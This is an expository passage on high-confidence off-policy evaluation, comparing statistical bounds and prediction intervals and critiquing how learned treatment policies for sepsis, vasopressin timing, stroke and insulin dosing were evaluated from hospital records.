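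With 10,000 trajectories in the same proportions, Hoeffding gives 0.73, empirical Bernstein 0.78 and Anderson 0.72, so empirical Bernstein has gone from the worst of the three to the best. Having 100 times as much data divides Hoeffding's whole margin by 10, to 0.11. It also divides the variance part of the Bernstein margin by 10, to 0.048, but it divides the range part by 100, to 0.008. The variance part is smaller than Hoeffding's margin because it uses the standard deviation, about 1.8, instead of the range, 9. The Bernstein bound becomes higher than Hoeffding's at about 160 trajectories, when both are still slightly below zero.

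The old policy succeeds 76% of the time. With 10,000 trajectories, only the empirical Bernstein bound would let the laboratory conclude that the new policy is better.

### Cutting off the upper tail

On the mountain-car data, the term for the range ruins the empirical Bernstein bound because $b$ is over a billion. Thomas and colleagues removed $b$ from the formula by capping each weighted return at a threshold $c$:

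$$Y_i=\min(X_i,c).$$

Capping can only reduce a value, so the expected value of $Y$ is at most $V(\pi)$. Any lower bound on the capped mean is therefore also a lower bound on the policy value. And since $Y$ lies between 0 and $c$, the empirical Bernstein bound applies to it with $c$ in place of $b$:

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb E[Y]\ \ge\ \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2S_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} ,$$

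where the second inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The full version of the theorem allows a different threshold for each trajectory, so the log can combine data from several old policies.

Lowering the threshold shrinks the margin but also lowers the average. With 100 trajectories in the two-action example, a threshold of 1.5 lowers the average from 0.84 to 0.54 but shrinks the margin from 1.26 to 0.30, so the bound rises from −0.42 to 0.24. With 10,000 trajectories, the margin is already small, so capping lowers the bound.

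The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed without looking at the data. If the laboratory tried many thresholds on the same log and reported the highest bound, it would favor bounds that were high by chance, and the reported bound could be too high in more than 5% of logs. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one twentieth of the trajectories to choose the threshold and compute the bound on the rest. They use the smaller part to predict the bound each threshold would give on the larger part, and choose the threshold with the highest prediction.

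They describe this way of choosing the threshold as ad hoc. It also works poorly for small logs, because one twentieth of 100 trajectories is only five. A laboratory with so little data would do better to choose the threshold based on experience with earlier policies.

On the mountain-car data, where the average was 0.191, the 95% lower bounds were:

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Truncated (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.154 |
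| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best threshold was around 100. To bring the margin down to 0.1, empirical Bernstein would need about 130 billion trajectories and Hoeffding about $3\times10^{20}$, so collecting more data would not have made either method practical.

The truncated bound also remains valid when coverage is incomplete, meaning that the new policy sometimes takes actions the old one never took. No logged trajectory contains such an action, so the weighted returns average less than the policy value, as if every trajectory containing one had earned a return of zero. This only makes the bound lower than necessary. The bound's validity does depend on returns never being negative, so, as Rawat notes, a laboratory with negative rewards must first shift its returns using a known lower limit.

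### Bounds from betting

A newer family of exact bounds treats the log as a series of bets. Suppose a sceptic thinks the policy value is only $\nu$. A gambler starts with $1 and, on each trajectory, stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the money on an asset that returns $X_i/\nu$ for every dollar. After $n$ trajectories the gambler has

$$W_n(\nu)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\lambda+\lambda\frac{X_i}{\nu}\right).$$

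If the true value is $\nu$, each dollar staked returns a dollar on average, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, the laboratory rejects $\nu$ as too low. The 95% lower bound is the smallest value the laboratory cannot reject. The method works without an upper limit on the weighted returns because the gambler can never lose more than the stake.

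In the two-action example with 100 trajectories, a fixed stake of 10% gives a bound of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for Anderson's and 0.24 for the truncated bound. With 10,000 trajectories, a smaller stake of 2% works better and gives 0.79. The laboratory must not choose the stake by looking at the results. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice by dividing the initial dollar among all possible stakes. With $n$ trajectories, the total is always at least what the best single stake would have earned divided by $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$, where $\pi \approx 3.14$. For 100 trajectories the divisor is about 18, so the bound in the example is still at least 0.44.

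Ryu and colleagues study single decisions, but their argument assumes only non-negative values with the same mean, so it also applies to weighted returns of whole trajectories. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives a betting bound as an alternative to the empirical Bernstein bound in its test for policy improvement, and notes that the betting bound is often tighter for skewed data.

Betting bounds also remain valid under repeated checks. In the advertising simulation, Thomas and colleagues got a lower bound of 0.077 clicks per visitor from two million trajectories, only just above the old policy's 0.0765. With three million more, they got 0.0803. Each bound alone has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one of the two is wrong can reach 10%. Ville's inequality covers the whole history of the bets, so the laboratory can check a betting bound after every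 trajectory and still keep the overall chance of error at or below 5%. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) develops bounds with this property for single decisions, including versions for data whose logging policy changed over time.

All of these bounds start from ordinary importance sampling, although weighted importance sampling had a much smaller typical error in the example (0.05 instead of 0.18). The bounds need independent terms, but weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, which makes every term depend on all the trajectories. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate bound for this estimator. It subtracts a margin that shrinks as the effective sample size grows, then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 to allow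 for the estimator's bias. In the paper's experiments, this bound was tighter than its main competitors. But the proof covers only single decisions in which exactly one action earns the reward, so the vial laboratory could not use the bound for whole trajectories.

### Approximate bounds need less data

Student's t-test, the bell-curve approximation from the diabetes experiment, gives the bound

$$\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n} ,$$

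where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is about 1.66 for 100 trajectories and $\delta$ at 5%. It doesn't contain $b$ at all. In the two-action example it gives 0.55 with 100 trajectories and 0.81 with 10,000.

The savings in data are large. Suppose the laboratory wants to show that the new policy beats the old one's 0.76, and the log has the expected proportions. It would need roughly this many trajectories:

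| Bound | Type | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Exact | 19,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Exact | 5,300 |
| Betting, 2% stake | Exact | 2,600 |
| Student's t | Approximate | 1,300 |

The bootstrap resamples the data instead of assuming a bell curve. The laboratory draws 100 trajectories at random from its log of 100, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate. It does this 2,000 times, sorts the results and takes the value 5% of the way up as the lower bound. A version called BCa corrects for skew.

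Thomas and colleagues' paper on policy improvement compared three methods on a skewed gamma distribution (shape 2), using 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 repetitions. The truncated bound was never wrong, so it was far more cautious than its 5% limit required. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time with few samples and approached 5% with many. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

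Thomas and colleagues argue that such approximations are acceptable because medical researchers already rely on BCa for high-stakes results. They add that every bound computed from past data assumes the future will resemble the past, which may be a worse approximation than the bell curve.

Both points are reasonable, but the gamma distribution was a mild test. Even in 100,000 draws from it, the largest is typically about seven times the mean, compared with about 1,650 times in the mountain-car data. Approximate bounds can also fail badly when the log happens to contain no failures. If a robot breaks 5% of vials, there is a 36% chance that it breaks none of the 20 a laboratory watches it handle. Every return is then 1, the sample variance is zero and every resample is identical, so both the t-test and the bootstrap give a lower bound of 100%. A bound with a stated error rate of 5% is therefore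 wrong at least 36% of the time. The exact bound for the same 20 successes is 86.1%.

### Bootstrapping with a learned model

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, aimed to reduce the amount of data still further, because robot laboratories rarely have thousands of trajectories. Their model-based bootstrap works as follows:

1. Resample the log with repeats.
2. Fit a model of the environment to the resampled trajectories.
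3. Run the new policy in that model and record its average return.
4. Repeat many times (they used 2,000) and take the value 5% of the way up.

A second method replaces steps 2 and 3 with a weighted doubly robust estimate. On Mountain Car and a task where a moving point must avoid cliffs, both methods generally got close to the true value with less data than bootstraps based on importance sampling alone. Their error rates were roughly 5% or lower.

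Resampling measures how much the estimate varies from log to log, but it cannot detect an error that every model shares. When Hanna and colleagues used an unsuitable type of model for the cliff task, the bound settled well below the true value however much data they added. That error was cautious, but they warn that a model can also overestimate the policy's value. In the earlier example of a log without BB trajectories, no resample would contain one either, so the bound would approach the mistaken estimate of 0.75 as the log grew, even if the true value were 0.48.

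The doubly robust version avoids this permanent error where the log has coverage, but with few trajectories it is biased towards the old policy's value. If the old policy is better, the bound may be too high. This matters less when the laboratory only wants to know whether the new policy is an improvement, because an estimate biased towards the old policy's value should not exceed that value.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, use the model differently. They simulate entire new logs under the old policy and re-estimate the new policy's value from each one. They prove that the resulting intervals become accurate as the log grows. In a small cliff-walking problem, they counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value in 100 repetitions:

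| Trajectories in the log | Model-based bootstrap | Resampling whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 93% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 200 | 88% | 94% |
| 500 | 95% | 93% |

The intervals from 50 trajectories averaged 687 points wide, in a task where falling off the cliff carries a 50-point penalty, and still missed the true value more than a quarter of the time. In the paper's other test problem, the intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time. A laboratory with a new robot would not know which of these problems its task resembles, or how many trajectories are enough.

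Hanna and colleagues recommend exact bounds where safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data. Their own method may be the only option when nobody knows the old policy's action probabilities, as in many hospitals. It also suits a new policy that always takes the same action in a given situation, because most importance weights are then zero. The choice should also depend on the consequences of an error. An approximate bound is enough for deciding which of several vial policies gets a supervised trial, since a mistake would waste only some time and glass. If the bound is the main reason for removing the supervision, the laboratory should collect the extra data that an exact bound needs.

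### Bounding harm instead of success

Unusually large weighted returns mostly make an approximate lower bound too cautious. If a log contains few of them, the estimate is too low, and if it contains many, the sample variance rises and widens the margin. The same skew is dangerous for an upper bound on harm, because a log with few large values can make the bound too low.

Suppose the new policy breaks the glass in a quarter of BB trajectories and never otherwise, so its true breakage rate is $0.36\times0.25$, or 9%. The old policy breaks it in only 1% of trajectories, so about 37% of logs with 100 trajectories will contain no breakage. For those logs, the t-test and the bootstrap will give an upper bound of zero on the new policy's breakage rate. Truncation would not help, because capping the weighted harm underestimates it.

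The laboratory can avoid this by scoring an unbroken vial as 1 and a broken one as 0, and computing a lower bound on the share that stay intact. For a log with the usual proportions and no broken glass, the t-test gives a loose but correct bound of 0.71, meaning a breakage rate of at most 29%. Hanna and colleagues similarly found that their bootstrap bounds based on importance sampling were overconfident when they did not rescale returns so that the lowest was zero.

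### From the average to a single episode

With enough data, a lower bound on policy value comes close to the average return, but the next episode can still be far from average. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that high-confidence evaluation methods cover only a policy's average effect, not this variation. An anaesthetist who wants to know how the next operation might go needs a prediction interval, a range that contains a single new return with a stated probability.

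Conformal prediction produces such intervals from any prediction method. Suppose a hospital has records of 99 operations under one dosing policy, none of them used to train its model. It predicts how many minutes each patient spent in the target range and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes, the interval for the next patient is the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes. The next patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gives wide intervals. The only requirement is that the new patient and the earlier ones be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived makes no difference. The 90% is an average over patients, so the chance could be lower for a particular group, such as children.

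Records from an old policy break this assumption, because the new policy would produce different trajectories. Weighted conformal prediction (2019) gives each past error an importance weight and finds the error size that covers 90% of the total weight. When trajectories are long, a few of them can hold much of the weight. In the two-action example, four trajectories have 36% of the weight, so their errors could determine the whole interval.

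Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, extend the method to tasks that continue indefinitely, such as long-term treatment. They use only $k$ recorded steps and fill in the rest with a random draw $\tilde G$ from a learned distribution of returns:

$$\tilde G^{(k)}(s_t)=\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h}+\gamma^k\,\tilde G(s_{t+k}) .$$

The importance weights multiply over $k$ steps instead of the whole trajectory. The method draws past segments at random in proportion to their weights, builds an interval from each sample of segments, and combines the intervals (50 in the experiments). Sampling scattered segments reduces the dependence between neighbouring steps.

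The guarantee is weaker than for ordinary conformal prediction. As the log grows, the interval contains the new return with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,|\hat w-w|-\sqrt{2L\,\gamma^k\,\bar W} .$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the intended level, $\hat w-w$ is the error in the estimated weights, $\bar W$ measures how far the learned distribution of returns is from the true one, and $L$ limits how concentrated the true returns can be. Using more recorded steps reduces the last term. When $\gamma = 0.8$, going from one step to five multiplies it by 0.64. But longer segments make the weights harder to estimate, and the method includes no rule for choosing $k$.

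In simulations, the intervals contained the new policy's return about 90% of the time, as intended, while intervals taken directly from the learned distribution contained it too rarely. However, the old and new policies were very similar. In the two-state test, no single step could change a weight by more than a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 in the two-action example.

Even a correct prediction interval can leave out the outcomes that matter most. The dosing policy described earlier keeps 19 patients in 20 in the target range for all 120 minutes of the operation and one patient in 20 out of it the whole time. An interval containing only 120 minutes would be correct for 95% of patients.

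### Variance and the worst outcomes

The spread of returns would distinguish this policy from one that keeps every patient in range for 114 minutes. Both average 114 minutes, but the standard deviation is about 26 minutes for this policy and zero for the other.

The laboratory cannot read this spread from the weighted returns. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, show that importance weights correct only the mean. In the two-action example the weighted returns have a variance of 3.10, while the new policy's actual returns have a variance of only 0.13. Chandak and colleagues instead use

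$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iR_i^2-\hat V_1\hat V_2 ,$$

where $\hat V_1$ and $\hat V_2$ are importance sampling estimates from separate halves of the log. Squaring a single estimate would introduce squared weights and bias the result. They provide both exact and bootstrap intervals for the variance. The estimate can be negative when data are scarce, and its error can grow exponentially with trajectory length.

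Variance also counts unusually good outcomes the same as unusually bad ones. A better measure for the anaesthetist is the average over the worst 5% of operations, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is 0 minutes for the policy that fails one patient in 20 and 114 minutes for the other.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) estimates the whole distribution of returns by calculating, for every level $x$, the weighted share of trajectories with returns up to $x$, then puts a confidence band around the entire curve. Bounds on the mean, the variance, any percentile and the CVaR follow from this band and hold simultaneously, so the hospital can examine several of them without dividing $\delta$. The bounds on the mean and variance often match or beat earlier bounds designed specifically for those quantities. For single decisions, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual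 Bandits* (2026) finds that bands based on the average squared weight are usually narrower than bands based on the largest weight, for the same reason that empirical Bernstein beats Hoeffding on large logs.

Bounding the worst outcomes requires much more data than bounding the average. If a log has an effective sample size of 25, the worst 5% of outcomes correspond to roughly one trajectory.

### What the bounds leave out

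The margins in all these methods cover chance variation between logs, but not errors that would be the same in every log.

- **Hidden confounding.** In the earlier example of the gravely ill patients, consider a policy of never giving the drug. The records suggest that 74% of patients would survive, although the true figure is 65%. With 100,000 such records, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound is 73%. The bound is wrong by eight percentage points, and nearly every log of that size would give a similar result.
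- **Changed conditions.** The laboratory can sometimes allow for a change it expects. If at most 10% of future vials will be of a new type, and the worst case is that the robot breaks all of those, a lower bound of 0.78 on the success rate becomes $0.9\times0.78$, or 0.70. No such correction is possible for a change nobody has thought of.
- **A wrong reward.** Suppose a camera decides whether each vial is intact and misses hairline cracks. The bound then applies to vials that look intact. Checking a sample of old vials under a microscope would show how often the camera was wrong under the old policy, but a new policy that grips harder may cause more of exactly the cracks it misses.

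## Judging a treatment policy from hospital records

Hidden confounding is a greater danger in hospital records than in a vial robot's logs, and confidence bounds don't account for it. Researchers have nevertheless used hospital records to estimate the value of many treatment policies, most prominently for sepsis.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known of these policies, the AI Clinician. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers trained it on intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital and sorted patients' measurements into 750 groups, or states. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

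The team built 500 candidate policies, each from a different grouping of patients. They used weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound on each policy's value, and kept the policy with the highest bound. Picking the highest of 500 bounds selects partly for luck, so they tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value there was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Ignoring discounting, these values correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the policy recommended.

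The researchers concluded that the policy's treatments had, on average, a reliably higher value than those of human clinicians. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced that the team planned to trial the system in UK hospitals.

### What the critics found

Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had shown how such estimates can fail. Three members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote the paper. The researchers trained a similar policy, also with 750 states, on sepsis patients from the same database and evaluated it on 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of those patients had received the policy's preferred treatment at every step. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all 3,855. Even a policy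 that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

One form of weighted importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the doctors and the learned policy. To see how this can happen, suppose 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs and have a 95% survival rate. The other 40 are gravely ill, all receive drugs and have a 60% survival rate. When evaluating a policy of never giving drugs, the method gives those 40 patients zero weight. It then divides by the remaining weight, so it estimates 95% survival for everyone, compared with 81% under the doctors. The records contain no information about how the gravely ill would have done without drugs.

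A learned model of the patients was no more reliable. It estimated the policy's value at about 70, although saving every patient would score only about 50 because of discounting.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that a policy must be good if mortality is lowest among patients whose doses match it. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both graphs were U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the doses matched. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, so the gap mostly reflected the actual dose. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy looks good on such a graph.

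The recommendations were unstable. When the researchers repeatedly sorted patients into 100 groups, each time from a different random starting point, the resulting policies agreed with the original one only 26% of the time.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found one of these warning signs in the AI Clinician paper. In most of its 500 models, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment. They also explained how the method can favour a learned policy. Some patients die despite good care, and their deaths lower the clinicians' score. If the learned policy would have treated those patients differently, their deaths have almost no weight in its score. A policy can therefore look better just by choosing different treatments from the doctors' for the patients most likely to die.

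Jeter and colleagues then built their own version, using records from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that their system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to treat patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a small part of the data and had cherry-picked one patient. These are fair points. They also argued that the no-drug score came only from the healthiest patients and had no bearing on the AI Clinician, which gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This argument is less convincing because it implies that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy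 above standard care. The score of a policy that gives more drugs can still come from an unusual minority of patients, those whose doctors happened to make the same choices as the policy throughout.

The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This keeps the policy away from untried treatments, but it is a low standard for evaluation. Stays averaged about 14 steps, and even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time at every step, only about one stay in 16,000 would match the policy throughout. The reply also reports that the team's model of patients reproduced the death rate almost exactly (22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%), but under the doctors' treatment, whose results were already in the data.

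Other sepsis policies have similar problems. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records, in which random treatment sometimes beat learned policies, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. A comparison with a random policy is therefore a sensible minimum. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a policy that sets tube feeding in intensive care. The learned policy's estimated mortality was 18.8%, compared with 22.8% under clinicians. Patients whose feeding departed from the learned policy had higher mortality, but departure from a random policy showed no such association. This makes the U-shaped artefact less likely. A policy that feeds everyone the same amount would be a harder comparison, because illness affects how much food patients can tolerate.

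### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock. These patients usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first, and randomised trials offer little guidance on when to add the second drug. The researchers trained a rule for deciding every hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward used in training combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

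They derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. In that external group, the rule would have used vasopressin much more often than the doctors did, and in less severe illness:

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
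| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at that time (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's value at 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. These are points of the combined reward, not percentage points of survival. For the 628 held-out California patients, the estimated difference was 15 points and the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the data from that group alone don't show whether the rule was better or worse than the doctors.

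The researchers also compared hours when the doctor's choice matched the rule with hours when it didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death in hospital were about a fifth lower when the choice matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were about half as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

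Doctors treated every patient, so the odds ratio doesn't compare patients treated by the rule with patients treated by doctors. At least 5,698 of the 10,217 external patients would have received vasopressin under the rule but never did. Among 2,362 patients who received it and for whom the rule recommended it, only 14% got it in the recommended hour. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) say in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that learning from such records is most reliable for refining existing practice, but the rule would make a large change, nearly tripling the use of vasopressin.

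The rule may also recommend vasopressin so often because vasopressin is the only treatment it controls. When Gottesman and colleagues let a learned policy control only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it overused the tube, and the overuse disappeared once the policy could also give fluids and vasopressors. The OVISS results don't show whether something similar happened with vasopressin.

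### How well OVISS ruled out confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, the strength an unrecorded cause would need to explain away the association. Because death was common, the calculation appears to approximate the risk ratio as 0.9, the square root of the odds ratio of 0.81. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27, so an unrecorded cause of that strength could make the result compatible with no benefit.

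Such a cause could be the source of the infection or the time when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. The records lacked both. The researchers also suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring. This is confounding, although they list it among the ways the rule could improve outcomes. An attentive team may start vasopressin early and also catch other problems sooner, and a rule on a screen would not reproduce that attention.

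The study includes three further checks:

- **Hospital differences.** Adding information about the hospital and intensive-care unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87 in the largest external dataset. The interval ran from 0.75 to 1.01, which just includes no effect.
- **An outcome that the rule should not affect.** Matching the rule had no clear association with whether death fell in an odd or even hour (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This could expose some statistical artefacts, but not confounding by severity, because a sicker patient is no likelier to die in an odd hour than in an even one.
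- **An arbitrary rule.** Matching a rule that always starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins was not associated with lower mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is more informative, because an analysis that made any early use of vasopressin look good would probably have favoured this rule too.

The result also depends on the researchers' modelling choices. The association was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. A weaker result with longer steps is not surprising, because they capture the timing of a drug less precisely, but a benefit that appears only under some reasonable choices needs confirmation.

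The rule has limited support from outside the records. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite VASST, a randomised trial of vasopressin in which patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They conclude that bedside use requires randomised trials. Under the rule, the doctor still decides the dose and when to stop the drug.

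### When severity enters through the reward

Causes that are in the records can distort an evaluation, as can the missing causes that an E-value concerns. Rhee (2026) found this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a study of 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. Rhee trained policies to choose among six options for preventing further clots, both soon after the stroke and at discharge. The effective sample size for importance sampling was only about 94, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

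The final reward came from the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, three months after the stroke:

$$r=-\frac{\text{mRS}}{6}-0.3\times[\text{died}]+0.1\times[\text{mRS}\le 1].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In one version, Rhee also subtracted 0.2 if the patient got markedly worse within 72 hours. With this penalty, the policy's estimated gain over doctors was 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37. That looks like strong evidence of a gain, but the gain equals only about 6% of one point on the scale.

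Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information about the patient that excluded treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes:

$$r=-\frac{\text{mRS}-\hat f(x_0)}{6},$$

where $\hat f(x_0)$ is the predicted score. Doing the same for early worsening reduced the gain to 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.291:

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
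|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Final outcome and early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Both, severity removed from final outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both, severity removed from both | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. It works like this:

1. The severity of a stroke affects both the drugs a patient receives and how well the patient recovers.
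2. The reward is based on recovery, so it mostly measures severity. Information unrelated to treatment predicted 70% of the variation in the three-month score.
3. Fitted Q-evaluation has to separate the effect of the drugs from the much larger effect of severity. If it does this imperfectly, it predicts better outcomes for drugs that milder patients tend to receive.
4. A policy trained on the same reward learns to prefer those drugs, and the evaluation then makes the same mistake in its favour.

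Suppose two drugs have no effect. Half the patients are mild cases who end up with an mRS score of 1, and half are severe cases who end up with a 4. Doctors give drug A to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, and drug B to the rest. Counting only the term $-\text{mRS}/6$, the average reward is −0.27 for patients on drug A and −0.42 for all patients. An evaluation that ignored severity would therefore show a gain of 0.15 from giving everyone drug A. Removing 93% of this error would still leave a gain of about 0.01, similar to Rhee's. If the reward is the actual score minus the predicted one, it is zero for every patient, so the false gain disappears.

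The E-value did not reveal this because severity was in the records, but the evaluation did not fully adjust for it. The figure of 18.37 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly reflects how precise the estimate seemed to be. Rhee had no risk ratio, so the calculation produced one by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, a conversion Rhee describes as non-standard. An E-value of 18.37 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 9.4, which is implausible for a benefit of 0.06 points.

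In a perfect evaluation, subtracting the predicted score would not change the gain, because the prediction is the same whichever policy treats the patient. The fall in the gain therefore suggests that the original evaluation had not adjusted for severity properly. But the study doesn't prove that severity caused the whole apparent gain. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the new reward also left out the separate terms for death and good recovery, so these changes may explain part of the fall. The p-values are also too small, because they come from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients.

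Removing severity may also remove some of the treatment's real effect, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. With severity removed from the final outcome and no penalty for early worsening, the estimated gain is 0.0033. Correcting for a 27% loss raises it to about 0.0045, which is still under 3% of one point. The final interval reaches 0.0075, so a small benefit remains possible.

The setting also left little to improve. Most eligible patients with an irregular heartbeat already received the recommended drugs, and 98.3% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions. The results may not apply to less well-treated patients or to decisions that depend on rapid changes. Still, a one-year version of the experiment gave a similar result, with the gain falling from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The check needs few resources, so researchers with other policies, including the OVISS policy, could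 run it on their own data.

### From records to patients

Better analysis of records cannot show how a policy will perform once a hospital uses it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends moving in stages as the risk permits: tests on records and in simulation, validation at other sites, silent running, limited advice to clinicians, and controlled trials.

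In silent running, the policy receives live patient data and stores its recommendations where the treating staff can't see them. This can reveal problems that don't appear in stored records. For example, the AI Clinician's data included some laboratory results that doctors would not have had in time for the decision. A silent run would show how often the policy had to act without such results, and whether its recommendations became erratic. It would not show whether the recommendations help, because doctors would still choose the treatment.

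Clinicians can also review a policy's recommendations before any patient receives them. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports that an insulin policy matched or exceeded senior clinicians on dosing error, safety, effectiveness and acceptability in such reviews. Reviewers can catch absurd doses, but a dose that looks right to an expert may still have a bad result.

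Once the policy starts advising clinicians, the hospital can find out whether they receive the advice in time, understand it and act on it. Comparing outcomes before and after would be weak evidence of the policy's effect, because staff, patients and other treatments may have changed too. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning patients to advice or usual care by chance, which on average balances severity and other factors that affect outcomes, whether or not they are recorded.

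Such a trial has to be large if the outcome is death. Suppose a rule reduces mortality from 40% to 35%, equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.81 over a whole stay. A trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. For frequent, low-risk decisions, such as whether to send an exercise reminder, researchers can randomise each decision separately and learn from far fewer people.

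### An insulin trial

Insulin dosing suits early trials because blood sugar responds within hours and staff can measure it repeatedly. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a policy that sets insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The developers first tested it in simulation and compared it with physicians. In one comparison, a blinded review, it did better than junior and intermediate-level doctors. They then ran a feasibility trial with 16 patients.

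The patients' average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 milligrams per decilitre), which met the trial's target. No patient had severe low blood sugar, and none had high blood sugar with ketosis, a build-up of acids that can become dangerous.

The trial had no comparison group. Blood sugar often improves in hospital anyway as staff adjust insulin and control meals, so the fall can't be credited to the policy alone. The small number of patients also limits the safety result. With no severe episodes among 16 patients, the exact 95% upper bound on the share who would have one is 17%. The trial shows that the approach is workable and justifies a larger study, as the developers also conclude.

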